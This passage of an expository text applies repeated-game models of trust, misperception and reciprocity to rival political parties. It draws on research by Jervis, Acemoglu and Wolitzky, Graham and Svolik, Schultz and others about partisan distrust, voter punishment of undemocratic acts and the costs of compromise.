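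The main objection is that the advantages of the disposition come from others believing that one has it. Once B has recognised A as a cooperator and held back, A does better by defecting, so it seems rational to look constrained and then cheat. Gauthier replied that people are partly transparent to each other, so those who intend to cheat tend to give themselves away. He also argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

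Critics reject the second step. Derek Parfit pointed out that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. A government might deter an attack by making itself certain to retaliate, but if the attack came anyway, retaliation that destroyed both countries would still be irrational. Similarly, A may benefit from being a party that keeps its word, yet have no self-interested reason to keep it on the last day of the deal. On this view, Gauthier's argument gives A a reason to make its own defection difficult in advance, for instance by handing control of its maps to an independent commission before B has to decide what to do with its own.

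## Mistaken beliefs about the other side and how distrust sustains itself

Party A can use the threshold belief to decide how to act on its estimate of party B, but that estimate may be wrong, and A's own conduct can keep it from finding out. After both parties have redrawn their electoral maps for years, B's record would be the same whether it always defects or plays tit-for-tat, so one more redraw by B gives A no reason to change its estimate.

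To learn more about B, A has to hold back twice in a row, because B can't respond to A's first restraint until the following round. With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9, A loses 1.9 points by doing this if B is hostile and gains 17 if B reciprocates from then on. Trying is worthwhile if A sees at least a 10 percent chance that B would reciprocate. If A puts the chance at 5 percent, it will never try, and its estimate will be the same thirty years later, even if B would have accepted a truce in any of those years. B may be making the same calculation about A.

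Experience corrects unfounded trust faster than unfounded distrust. If A wrongly believes that B will hold back, A finds out when B draws its next map. The mistaken beliefs that survive between old rivals should therefore mostly be too pessimistic.

### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

Students of international relations have argued for decades about the same problem between states. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) described two opposite ways that misjudging an adversary can lead to war. In the spiral model, associated with the First World War, two states could settle their differences but exaggerate each other's hostility. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and the threats confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, associated with the Second World War, an aggressive state underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight and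 takes their offers of compromise as a sign of weakness.

The two models imply opposite policies for A because a frightened rival is in a stag hunt and an aggressive one is in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither firmness nor conciliation is a good general rule. Jervis argues that disputes over the two models are mostly about what the adversary wants, and only secondarily about theory.

An escalating feud does not show whether the two sides are driven by mutual fear or by incompatible aims. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. On Jervis's reading, the exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, although it looked like a spiral and both sides made many misjudgements. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather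 fight than allow it. Two parties that retaliate more harshly after every election may be frightening each other, or they may want things that they can't both have.

Jervis nonetheless thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders with peaceful intentions assume that other states recognize those intentions, so they mistake defensive reactions for aggression. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was confident that China knew it had nothing to fear. When China intervened, American leaders concluded that it must be implacably hostile. Threats also attract more attention than restraint, because restraint often means that nothing happens. For example, the news covers a party redrawing an electoral map, but not a party leaving one alone for another ten years.

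This judgement rests on selected cases. Jervis points out that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so they know little about how accurate perceptions are when things go well. He also notes that a single outcome can't refute a probability estimate. If A thinks B is 70 percent likely to be hostile and B turns out not to be, A may still have judged the evidence correctly.

His practical advice is to choose a policy that will not fail disastrously if the guess about the adversary is wrong. The policy has to combine a believable willingness to fight with reassurance and a real interest in the other side's concerns, and he admits that nobody had fully worked out how to do this. Conditional reciprocity roughly fits this advice, because it penalises an aggressive rival and still offers a frightened one a truce. The penalty must also be something the rival dislikes. Jervis's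 *Deterrence and Perception* compares the problem to Br'er Rabbit, who wanted his captor to throw him into the brier patch. A party that threatens to shut down the government may be offering a fight that its rival's members want.

### How one misread act starts a feud, and how time can end it

The spiral model explains how conflict starts but not why most conflicts stop. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) built a model that explains both. Two groups play a stag hunt, and each group is either normal or bad. A normal group wants to cooperate if the other does, and a bad one always defects. The groups take turns acting through a succession of leaders. Each leader sees only the other group's latest move, responds to it, and then makes a new move that the other group's next leader will see. Leaders mistake a cooperative move for a defection with probability π but never mistake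 a defection for cooperation.

The stag-hunt payoffs used earlier (R = 5, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) show how this works. Suppose each party starts out thinking that the other is equally likely to be normal or bad, and misreads one cooperative move in a hundred. If A cooperates, it gets 5 if B is normal and reads the move correctly, and otherwise 0. If A defects, B will too, and A gets 1. Writing μ for the probability that B is bad, A should cooperate if

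5 × 0.99 × (1 − μ) ≥ 1,

which means for any μ up to 79.8 percent.

A therefore begins by cooperating. B usually sees this correctly, and since a bad party never appears to cooperate, B knows that A is normal and cooperates too. But one time in a hundred, B mistakenly sees a defection. B would always see a defection if A were bad, but only one time in a hundred if A were normal, so B's belief that A is bad rises from 50 to 99 percent, and B defects. A's next leader sees B's defection, does not know that B was reacting to a mistake, and defects too, which starts a feud.

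Later leaders know that a single misreading, at any time since the parties last made a fresh start, would be enough to explain the defection they are looking at. After t rounds, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − (1 − π)^t. If μ₀ is the initial suspicion, a leader who sees a defection should therefore believe that the other party is bad with probability

μₜ = μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)^t)].

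| Rounds since the last fresh start | Belief that a party seen defecting is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 30 | 79% |

In round 30 the belief drops below 79.8 percent, and the leader whose turn it is cooperates whatever the other side seems to have done. If the other party is normal and reads the move correctly, cooperation returns until the next misreading. The belief drops because, after so many chances for an accident, a defection is much weaker evidence that the rival is hostile, not because anyone has become friendlier or learned anything good about the rival.

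Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that feuds last longer when the parties start out more suspicious, when misplaced trust costs more, and when mutual conflict is easier to bear. Clearer communication has a less obvious effect. The next table keeps the other numbers the same and varies only the chance of a misreading:

| Chance of misreading a cooperative move | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds in which two normal parties see a defection |
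|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 18% |
| 1% | 30 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 288 | 13% |

If misreadings are rare, an apparent defection is stronger evidence of hostility, so the parties take longer to try cooperating again. In this example, two parties that both want to cooperate spend at least 13 percent of their time in conflict, however rare misreadings become. Reducing initial suspicion helps much more than reducing misreadings. If each party had initially seen only a 5 percent chance that the other was bad, then with a misreading rate of 1 percent, at least one of them would try again by the second round, and they would spend about 1.5 percent of their time in conflict.

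Real leaders don't count rounds so exactly. If leaders in the model don't know how long the parties have been dealing with each other, they restart cooperation at random, with about a 3 percent chance each round in this example. Feuds also keep ending if leaders remember any fixed number of past moves, or a limited list of old grievances. The mathematics is the same if π stands for a share of extremists who defect even though their party is normal. A party can therefore look hostile because a few of its legislators act on their own.

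The main example is Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, who fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902 and then lived together more peacefully for four decades. In the 1940s the Conservatives came to fear that the growing Liberals would shut them out of power for good. When the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was shot dead in 1948, crowds rioted in Bogotá. The Conservatives took the riots for a Liberal attack, and the violence grew into a long civil war. In 1957 the parties agreed to share power. Hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez led the effort, which fits a model in which peace doesn't require anyone to soften. But exhaustion could have produced the same history, so the case illustrates the model without testing it.

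The model also depends on the game being a stag hunt. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if each encounter were a prisoner's dilemma, their short-lived players would always defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, a fresh start can succeed only if the parties value their future dealings and cheating is punished. An earlier version of the paper, *Cycles of Distrust* (2012), applies the mechanism to political participation and derives cycles of polarisation.

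### When a feud becomes permanent

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three problems that people usually treat as one. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, as when party A doubts that party B wants a truce. Misperception is seeing an adversary's actions inaccurately, as when A mistakes B's court-ordered electoral map for a power grab. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived or how much it trusts you, as when B doesn't realise that A saw the map as a power grab, and so thinks A's retaliation was unprovoked.

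Whether a feud can last for ever depends mainly on whether each party can tell when the other has misread it. Suppose both now can, and both remember everything. If A mistakes B's cooperation for hostility and retaliates, B knows why and so learns little about A from the retaliation. B continues to cooperate until A reads one of its moves correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal parties under these conditions eventually settle into permanent peace.

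Suppose neither party can see the other's misreadings, each initially thinks the other is equally likely to be normal or bad, and one reading in a hundred is wrong. If B misreads A's cooperation as defection in the first round, B becomes 99 percent sure that A is bad, so B defects. A knows that one of them may have misread the other, but this is so unlikely that A becomes 98 percent sure that B is bad. From then on both defect. Even a normal party would now defect, so further defections provide no new evidence and neither belief changes.

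The feud becomes permanent because A's suspicion, at 98 percent, is above the limit for cooperating, which is again about 80 percent. If the parties had begun with only 5 percent suspicion and misread one move in twenty, the same accident would have raised B's suspicion to 51 percent, and both would have kept cooperating.

Parties with long memories stay stuck in distrust, while forgetful ones recover. A party with a full record knows that the trouble began with the rival's first move, when an accident was least likely, and nothing that happens later weakens that evidence. A leader who knows only about the latest defection has to allow for the many earlier accidents that could have led to it.

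The permanence depends on the strong assumption that the players care only about the current round, and so never cooperate just to learn more. If A did look ahead and its δ were above about 0.92, it should cooperate once even if it were 98 percent sure that B was bad. Few governments weigh the next term that heavily, though a party that negotiates with its rival every month might.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that leaders can also break a feud with acts that are hard to misread. Nelson Mandela wore the jersey of South Africa's national team during the 1995 Rugby World Cup, although people had until then associated it with apartheid. Outside organisations can help by showing each side what the other has misread. For the reason given above, making misreadings rarer achieves less unless mistrust also falls.

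Accurate perception matters in a different way if B is aggressive, as in Jervis's deterrence model. Suppose B moves first and has the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, while A has stag-hunt payoffs and wants to match whatever B does. In equilibrium, B defects some of the time and A retaliates against only some apparent defections. If B never defected, A would dismiss every apparent defection as its own mistake, which B could exploit. B would not always defect either, because A would then always retaliate and B would do better to stop. If A misreads 1 percent of B's cooperative moves, B defects 2 percent of the time and A retaliates against 50 percent of apparent defections. If A misreads 10 percent, the figures rise to 17 and 54 percent. Because B defects more often when A misreads more often, A has good reason to want independent monitoring of the maps even if it is unsure which kind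 of rival it faces.

### What partisans get wrong about each other

If experience corrects misplaced trust more readily than misplaced distrust, rival partisans should think worse of each other than is warranted. American surveys consistently find that they do. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 people and followed another 2,707 over time. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanised each other to the same degree, but each side thought the other's feelings were about twice as strong as they were.

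Dislike alone does not stop a party from keeping a truce, so beliefs about what the other side would do matter more here. Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, asked 1,973 Americans about seven undemocratic acts, such as banning the other party's rallies or closing polling stations in towns that support it. People said which acts they would support themselves and which they thought their opponents would support. Dizikes, in *Facing up to democratic distrust*, gives the averages:

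| | Acts they would support, out of seven | Acts their opponents think they would support |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Republicans | 1.2 | 5.0 |

The people who thought worst of their opponents were also the most willing to break the rules themselves. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) found that, in a sample of 2,200 Americans, people valued free and fair elections but severely underestimated how much the other party valued them.

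Partisans are also wrong about who their opponents are. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites a survey by Ahler and Sood in which people guessed that 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2.2 percent, and that 32 percent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when it was 6 percent.

The errors may come more from competition than from partisanship. In seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people in all, Lees and Cikara (2020) found that people overestimated how negatively another group viewed their group's conduct, but only when the groups were competing. They made similar errors when guessing the views of an unnamed group, and even those of members of their own group. Two parties working on a joint project might therefore judge each other more accurately than they would in an election campaign.

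All these comparisons treat what people say about themselves as true, but people have reason to make themselves look good. *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (Druckman 2022) reports an experiment in which respondents who cared more about the impression they made reported less support for undemocratic acts and partisan violence, which is consistent with some of them hiding it. Attitudes can also shift when something is at stake. *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (Petrova 2026) reports a study in which people's views on bending the rules often depended on which party would gain. Some of the gap between 1.2 and 5.0 may therefore be understatement by one side rather than exaggeration by the other, though it would take a great deal of understatement to explain the whole gap.

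### Whether corrections work

If mistaken beliefs about opponents make partisans more willing to break the rules, correcting those beliefs should make them less willing. In an experiment with 2,543 people, Braley and colleagues told one group how opponents had actually answered questions about breaking democratic norms. That group rated their opponents' willingness to break the norms at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 among people who weren't told. The informed group also became less willing to break the norms themselves or to vote for candidates who would. A further experiment with 1,848 people made the researchers' aim harder to guess and gave similar results.

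The finding also holds outside the American two-party system. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the experiment in Germany, which has a multiparty system. The correction lowered participants' own willingness to subvert democratic norms from 0.25 to 0.19, an effect 8 percent larger than the original in standardised terms.

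The effect of a correction can last beyond the survey in which people read it. Mernyk and colleagues, whose research Druckman builds on, found that partisans overestimated their opponents' support for violence by 245 to 442 percent. A brief correction reduced people's own support for violence, and the effect was still detectable about a month later. A month is a short time in a conflict between parties, and people would normally see many messages during that month that contradict the correction.

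Druckman tested the effects of such messages in July 2022. The study's 1,384 American partisans first estimated their opponents' support for violence and for undemocratic acts, and overestimated both by roughly 25 to 30 points on a 100-point scale. They then gave their own views. One group did so without any correction, and a second did so after seeing their opponents' real answers. A third group saw those answers with a short warning that polls can be unreliable and had performed badly in 2020. The fourth saw them with evidence unfavorable to the other party.

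| What people saw | Own support for partisan violence (0–100) | Own support for undemocratic acts (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Correction | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction and doubts about polls | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction and contrary evidence | 12.8 | 24.4 |

The correction cut support for violence by 40 percent and support for undemocratic acts by 35 percent. A few sentences casting doubt on the correction removed almost all of this effect. Contrary evidence removed most of it: support for violence was no longer measurably lower than without any correction, and support for undemocratic acts was still measurably lower, but by a narrow margin.

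The contrary messages in the experiment were truthful. One cited political scientists' finding that more than 95 percent of the other party would still vote for a candidate with undemocratic positions. A campaign that wants to keep its supporters afraid can therefore cancel a correction without inventing anything. A would struggle to calm B's voters by publishing favourable polls of its own voters, since B's leaders can answer with unfavourable polls that are just as accurate.

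Fewer people have a motive to contradict a message that both parties endorse. Druckman notes that in a comparison of 25 ways to strengthen support for democracy, one of the most effective was a joint statement by candidates of both parties that they would accept the election result. In 2020 the two candidates for governor of Utah, Spencer Cox and Chris Peterson, appeared together in a television advertisement of this kind. Following the other side's news may also help correct mistaken beliefs. PsyPost's *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides* describes research co-authored by Moore-Berg in which people who followed more of the other side's news had less pessimistic beliefs about how that side saw them. The researchers had expected the opposite. The result is only a correlation, and less fearful people may be more willing to follow that news in the first place.

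### Games for money across party lines

Games played for money can show whether partisans will give something up because of their beliefs, which surveys can't do. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood had Americans play two such games. In the trust game, the first player sends money, which is increased before it reaches the second player, who decides how much to return. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give and the recipient has no say. Players gave more to members of their own party in both games, and the difference was larger in the dictator game. Distrust can't explain the bias in the dictator game, where the giver has nothing to fear from the recipient, so some of it must be dislike.

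According to *Why partisans feel hated*, research by Eugen Dimant shows that pessimism about whether the other side will cooperate also breeds conflict. Better information could reduce that pessimism but would do little about dislike of the other side. A can learn less from these games about whether a rival party would keep a truce, because strangers play them for small sums and usually meet only once.

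### Hostile leaders with milder voters

Most of this evidence concerns voters, but A negotiates with B's leaders, who decide whether to redraw the maps. Those leaders could be as hostile as A believes even if their supporters are not. Some leaders may also create the misperception. Gabriel Lenz, one of Braley's co-authors, argues in Dizikes's article that would-be authoritarians often accuse their opponents of breaking the rules. Their supporters then see their own leader's rule-breaking as making up for an unfair advantage the other side already had.

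The objection is largely right about what the surveys can prove. If A learns that B's voters would break 1.2 democratic norms rather than 5, it should raise its estimate of how likely B is to reciprocate only if those voters would punish or replace leaders who don't. If the voters go along with whatever their leaders do, A should not raise its estimate.

But leaders can be mistaken too. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which state legislators became less supportive of undemocratic practices after learning more accurately what the other party's supporters thought. In Bram's experiments, described earlier, politicians were about as willing as the public to entrench their own party, which doesn't suggest that politicians are unusually hostile. However, legislators risk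 nothing by giving moderate answers on a questionnaire, and state legislators are not the national leaders who often set a party's strategy.

A leader who refuses to cooperate out of fear and one who stirs up fear for advantage can behave the same way for years, but only the frightened leader is making a mistake that better information could correct. A party can learn something about which kind of leader it faces by offering terms that would protect its opponents even if it were hostile, such as a law that limits how both parties draw electoral districts, starting on the same date. A frightened leader has reason to accept, while one who wants the extra seats that come from drawing favorable districts has reason to refuse. A refusal wouldn't prove that the leader was seeking advantage, because a leader who wanted to accept might expect to lose the party leadership for doing so.

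## Voters and party members who reward or punish cooperation

The models so far have mostly treated each party as one player. In practice, a few leaders and legislators decide whether to cooperate, and their payoffs can differ from the party's because they answer to voters and factions that can replace them. In the United States, they also answer to the smaller group of voters who choose a party's candidates in primary elections.

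Even a modest risk of removal can lead a leader to break a truce that greatly benefits her party. Suppose party B plays grim trigger and party A has a discount factor δ of 0.9, with the standard payoffs. A lasting truce is then worth 30 to A, and breaking it is worth 14. Now suppose A's leader loses her position with probability k after each round in which she cooperates, gets nothing after that, and is safe if she defects. Cooperating is worth 3/[1 − 0.9(1 − k)] to her, which falls below 14 once k exceeds about 13 percent. Above that level, she does better by breaking the truce, even though keeping it is worth more than twice as much to her party.

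Voters can also push their leaders toward cooperation by punishing defection. If B's voters would punish B for exploiting A, then A can reasonably refrain from exploiting B even if B's leaders are hostile.

### Whether voters punish defection

American voters do punish undemocratic conduct, but usually not enough to change who wins. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) gave 1,691 voters a series of choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in traits such as party, policies, age and profession. Some had also taken an undemocratic position, such as supporting redrawing districts to gain seats or saying that a governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party appointed.

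Across all the choices, an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50 to 38.3 percent. In the contests that resembled real ones, with the usual combinations of party and policy, the loss was 3.5 points. If the voters who leave all switch to the opponent, that reduces the candidate's lead by 7 points. In 2016, only about 5 percent of winning candidates for the US House won by less than that.

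Few voters punish their own party's candidate for taking an undemocratic position, partly because doing so usually means helping the other party. When neither candidate had taken such a position, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate over the other party's. When only their own party's candidate had taken one, 54.8 percent still did, which means the candidate lost the support of only 13.1 percent of those who would otherwise have chosen them.

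Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which voters dislike two things about a candidate: distance from their own policy views, and undemocratic conduct. A voter with ideal policy x loses α(x − x₁)² if a candidate with policy x₁ wins, and loses a further m if that candidate is undemocratic. If the opponent's policy is x₂, the voter who is just willing to support the undemocratic candidate is no longer halfway between the two, but closer to that candidate by

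m / (2α|x₁ − x₂|).

The candidate loses everyone in that gap, and the gap shrinks as the candidates move apart. Suppose voters are spread evenly from −2 to 2, with m = 0.4 and α = 1. Undemocratic conduct loses a candidate 5 percent of the vote if the two candidates stand at −0.5 and 0.5, but only 2.5 percent if they stand at −1 and 1. Voters are just as attached to democracy in the second case, but they punish half as much because they have more to lose if the other side wins.

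The experiment's results fit this model. Among respondents whose own policy views were equally far from both candidates', 12.9 percent deserted the undemocratic candidate, compared with about 3 percent of those who strongly preferred one candidate's policies. Democrats and Republicans also judged the other party more harshly than their own, to about the same degree. This makes primaries a weak check on undemocratic candidates, because the voters who would punish a candidate most severely belong to the other party and in most states can't vote in its opponent's primaries.

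Respondents risked nothing by their answers, but Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. Greg Gianforte, one of the two main candidates in Montana's 2017 special election for the US House, assaulted a journalist the day before the vote. Most of the state's registered voters were absentee voters, who had already cast their ballots, so the researchers could compare them with people who voted on election day. Politically moderate precincts turned against Gianforte, but the assault made no visible difference in strongly partisan ones.

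A later study, *Partisan or Principled?* (2025), compared Republicans and Democrats in two experiments with 2,352 people. In the first, on restricting postal ballots, Republicans tolerated the violation more than Democrats did and responded more to whether it helped their party. In the second, on closing polling places, Petrova reports that the two groups behaved almost identically. If one party's supporters cared less about democratic norms, the gap should have appeared both times. The pattern also extends beyond the United States. In research described by the University of Oxford on how far voters in different countries penalise undemocratic candidates, people again put policy and party first, especially on immigration and same-sex couples' rights.

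A therefore can't rely on B's voters to make B keep its word, especially in B's safest districts, where B's legislators have the most freedom to act.

### Who started it

Voters are more tolerant of rule-breaking if they think the other side did it first. Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister (2025), in *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior*, tested this with 1,500 Americans in July 2023. Everyone read about several acts by unnamed politicians, and for each act a random half also learned what the other side had done earlier. In all but one case, the other side had done the same kind of thing. In the exception, a governor ignored court rulings after a rival party had packed the courts with loyalists.

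| Act | Called it justified: no provocation | Called it justified: other side acted first | Called it democratic: no provocation | Called it democratic: other side acted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing districts to win seats | 24% | 37% | 29% | 36% |
| Expanding the courts to add allies | 31% | 38% | 36% | 40% |
| Ignoring court rulings | 24% | 32% | 31% | 34% |

Hearing about the provocation had the largest effect on views of electoral maps, where independents reacted much as partisans did. On court packing, independents became 13 percentage points more likely to call it justified and 13 points more likely to call it democratic, while partisans' views did not measurably change. Independents had started out more critical than partisans, and hearing about the provocation brought them close to the partisans' position. A party that hopes independents will judge retaliation neutrally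 may therefore find that they excuse it most readily.

Even so, a clear majority did not think retaliatory gerrymandering was justified. Lupu and colleagues also asked about the general principle in 15 Latin American countries, many of which have few committed partisans. The share who agreed that politicians they support may act "at the margin of the law" if the other side does ranged from 28 percent in Colombia to 60 percent in El Salvador. Their similar experiments in Colombia and Peru found weaker effects, often too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest this is because voters in a two-party system hear the justification more often, and always about the same "other side".

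Dislike of the other party may matter less than expected in whether people excuse undemocratic acts by their own. *When they go low, we kick them* reports experiments with 4,040 people in England and 4,084 in the United States, in which learning about opponents' transgressions doubled the likelihood of endorsing undemocratic acts by one's own party. This effect did not depend on how strongly people disliked the other side, although Janssen, Kern and Werner had proposed in *An eye for an eye* that people who loathe their opponents would be quicker to see those opponents' conduct as undemocratic, and then to excuse breaches by their own side. Many of the 907 participants who explained their answers in their own words saw retaliation as a moral duty, needed to restore fairness and protect democracy.

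Such voters help conditional reciprocity up to a point. They make A's threat to retaliate more believable, because A's leaders can carry it out with less political damage. They also punish B for striking first. Suppose that, starting from the standard payoffs, voters reduce a party's payoff by half a point in every round in which it defects. This lowers the payoffs from exploitation and mutual conflict, and the lowest δ that supports a truce falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. If voters punish only the first, unprovoked defection, the threshold is about 0.43, because a long feud brings no further punishment at the polls. If each party's voters believe that the other party started the feud, neither party is punished and the threshold returns to 0.5.

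Braley and colleagues found that many partisans already expect their opponents to subvert democracy. A leader who commits the first breach of cooperation can therefore often present it as retaliation. Parties could counter this by agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach and asking an outside body to record who committed the first one.

### When voters turn on their own side

Partisans do not excuse everything their own side does. In *Electoral costs of political retaliation*, Myers, Wander and McGrath (2025) showed Americans a mock newspaper report about a governor whom the state's largest business had criticised over a bill. In one version the governor did nothing, in another he spoke out against the business, and in a third he also removed its tax benefits, urged a boycott and introduced a law to block its future growth. The researchers randomly assigned the governor to the respondent's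 own party or the other one. They ran the experiment with 528 people in February 2024 and repeated it with 490 in April.

Speaking out did not lower people's willingness to vote for the governor. Retaliating lowered it by 4.1 points on a 20-point scale if he was from their own party, and by 2.2 points if he was not. For a governor of their own party, the drop was 4.8 points among Democrats and 3.1 among Republicans, and both groups went from leaning towards voting for him to leaning against it. Contrary to their expectations, the researchers did not find that partisans went easier on their own side or that Republicans were more accepting than Democrats.

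This result is compatible with Graham and Svolik's 3.5 points because the two experiments measured different things. Myers and colleagues asked how likely people were to vote for one governor, without naming an opponent, so respondents could express disapproval without helping the other party. Sharing the respondent's party still raised willingness to vote for the governor by nearly 7 points, more than retaliation reduced it. A Republican disgusted with a Republican governor may therefore still vote for him over a Democrat.

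The victim was also a company rather than the rival party. Voters may object more to harming a business they see as a bystander than to harming opponents they believe would do the same. And the report stated outright that the governor meant to hurt the company's profits, whereas a party that redraws an electoral map can say it is correcting an unfair one.

Other evidence is also mixed. Carey and co-authors found in another choice experiment, cited by Myers and colleagues, that voters were no more willing to forgive their own party's candidates for breaking democratic principles than the other party's. Frye found that immediately after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Donald Trump's favourability fell more among people who had voted for him than among others. His voters' ratings of him had further to fall, but they did react. Partisans can evidently recognise a breach by their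 own side, but it is difficult to get them to act on it when their only other choice is a party they dislike.

### Whether voters punish cooperation

Leaders also have to consider how much support they could lose by showing restraint. A 2025 preprint, *Electoral Dynamics of Constitutional Hardball*, reports several experiments on what happens when party leaders try to stop their own side from using constitutional hardball. The leaders lowered their supporters' enthusiasm for such tactics, but the same supporters became less likely to vote for or otherwise help politicians who gave up an advantage and compromised with the other party. The other party's voters didn't make up for the loss and, if anything, became more active against the politician who had held back.

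The preprint calls this a "compromise penalty" and suggests that hardball in defence of democracy may work better than building an alliance across party lines. The penalty is a finding about voters, but whether hardball works better also depends on how the rival responds. A party that avoids the penalty by defecting may lose more to retaliation than it would have lost at the polls. The penalty still matters in close elections, where a few supporters staying home can decide the result.

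The evidence on ordinary legislation is more favourable to compromise. *Rejecting Compromise* (Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, 2020) studies "half-loaf" offers, which move policy part of the way towards what a legislator wants. For example, a legislator who wants to raise a tobacco tax from $1 to $2 a pack may have to vote on a rise to $1.50. In the book's surveys, between 13 and 23 percent of the state legislators and city officials rejected such offers.

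Legislators who rejected compromises did so largely because they feared punishment from voters. Anderson and colleagues found that legislators who thought their voters were very likely to punish a compromise were 21 percent less likely to vote for it. When asked whom they feared, most legislators named primary voters rather than the general electorate or campaign donors.

Legislators' fear that voters will punish them for compromising has some basis, but such punishment is rare. In survey experiments, most voters, including most primary voters, rewarded a legislator for compromising. The exceptions were primary voters of the legislator's own party who opposed the particular compromise. They made up about a third of her primary electorate. UC Santa Barbara's *A Recipe for Gridlock* estimates that the group behind legislators' fears is typically about 15 percent of voters.

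A minority of voters can decide a primary if they care more about a compromise than everyone else does. Suppose a legislator expects 60 percent of the primary vote, and a third of her supporters oppose the compromise. If half of those opponents desert her and the compromise wins nobody over, her share falls to 50 percent. Voters who like the compromise may approve of her more, but most of them were already voting for her or will not choose a candidate on that issue. She also has to cast many votes like this in the legislature, each of which angers a different group and can be used against her by a challenger.

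The failure of one conservation bill shows how refusing to cooperate can backfire. In 2000 Chris Cannon, a Republican congressman from Utah, introduced a bill to protect the San Rafael Swell, an area of canyons and ancient rock carvings that visitors and vehicles were damaging. Local commissioners and the Democratic administration's interior secretary supported it. Members of Congress who wanted stronger protection proposed amendments that drove away the original supporters. A moderate Republican offered milder substitutes, one of which passed by 212 votes to 211. Another failed, the House then voted to ban off-highway vehicles from parts of the area, and Cannon withdrew the bill. For almost twenty years, the Swell had far less protection than the original bill would have given it, which left the environmentalists' allies worse off by their own standards. The episode doesn't prove that they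 refused to cooperate because they feared primary voters.

When party B turns down an offer of compromise, it may look to party A as if B prefers conflict. But B's legislators may want the deal and fear that voters will punish them for supporting it. To test whether privacy helps, Anderson and colleagues asked state legislators to imagine a negotiation. Those who imagined a private meeting thought they were more likely to compromise than those who imagined a public one. A can therefore learn more about B from a private approach than from a public challenge, which obliges B's members to perform for their own supporters. However, voters can't reward or punish what they don't see, and privacy makes it easier for B to deny having agreed to anything.

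Voters may also see compromise and restraint differently. A compromise law gives supporters part of what they wanted, and the legislator can point to it at the next election. A party that declines to redraw an electoral map in its favor can point only to seats it might have won. This may be why most voters reward compromise, while *Electoral Dynamics of Constitutional Hardball* finds a penalty for restraint.

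### Whether hawks or doves can better afford the first move

People often say that it took an anti-communist like Richard Nixon to visit communist China, because nobody could accuse him of being soft. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz (2005) examined this idea in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, using a model of two states that distrust each other. A leader decides whether to cooperate with a rival that may exploit her, and voters then decide whether to keep her in office. They see the outcome but not whether she had good reason to take the risk. Schultz concludes that hawks are in a better domestic political position to cooperate first.

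In a simplified example, a leader privately learns the chance that the rival will reciprocate, and voters regard every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Voters would want her to try cooperating if the chance is at least 50 percent. A dove tries at 20 percent or more, because she values peace more than the voters do. A moderate hawk tries only at 55 percent or more, and a strong hawk only at 70 percent or more.

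| Leader | Succeeds | Tries and fails | Chance that a failed attempt had been worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 48.0% | 32.0% | 39% |
| Moderate hawk | 34.9% | 10.1% | 100% |
| Strong hawk | 25.5% | 4.5% | 100% |

If a hawk's overture fails, voters can infer that it was a sensible risk, because she would not have taken a bad one. If a dove's overture fails, they have to conclude that it was probably a bad bet, and they have reason to replace her. A dove who wants to stay in office may therefore pass up even a very good opportunity. If an overture has a 90 percent chance of success, she still has a 10 percent chance of losing her job over an attempt that voters would have approved had they known the odds.

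Left to themselves, though, doves would achieve more truces than hawks, since they try more often. A strong hawk misses many opportunities that voters would have wanted her to take. A moderate hawk does better, because she is just as safe from blame and tries more often. Although a hawk can have more credibility with her own supporters than a dove does, B may trust her less, because a hawk is more likely to be setting a trap.

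The table also shows why famous examples can mislead. The strong hawk succeeds in 85 percent of her attempts and the dove in only 60 percent, although they face the same rival. The hawk succeeds more often because she picks easier cases, not because her reputation changes how the rival behaves. Laureano Gómez's part in Colombia's power-sharing deal could mislead for the same reason.

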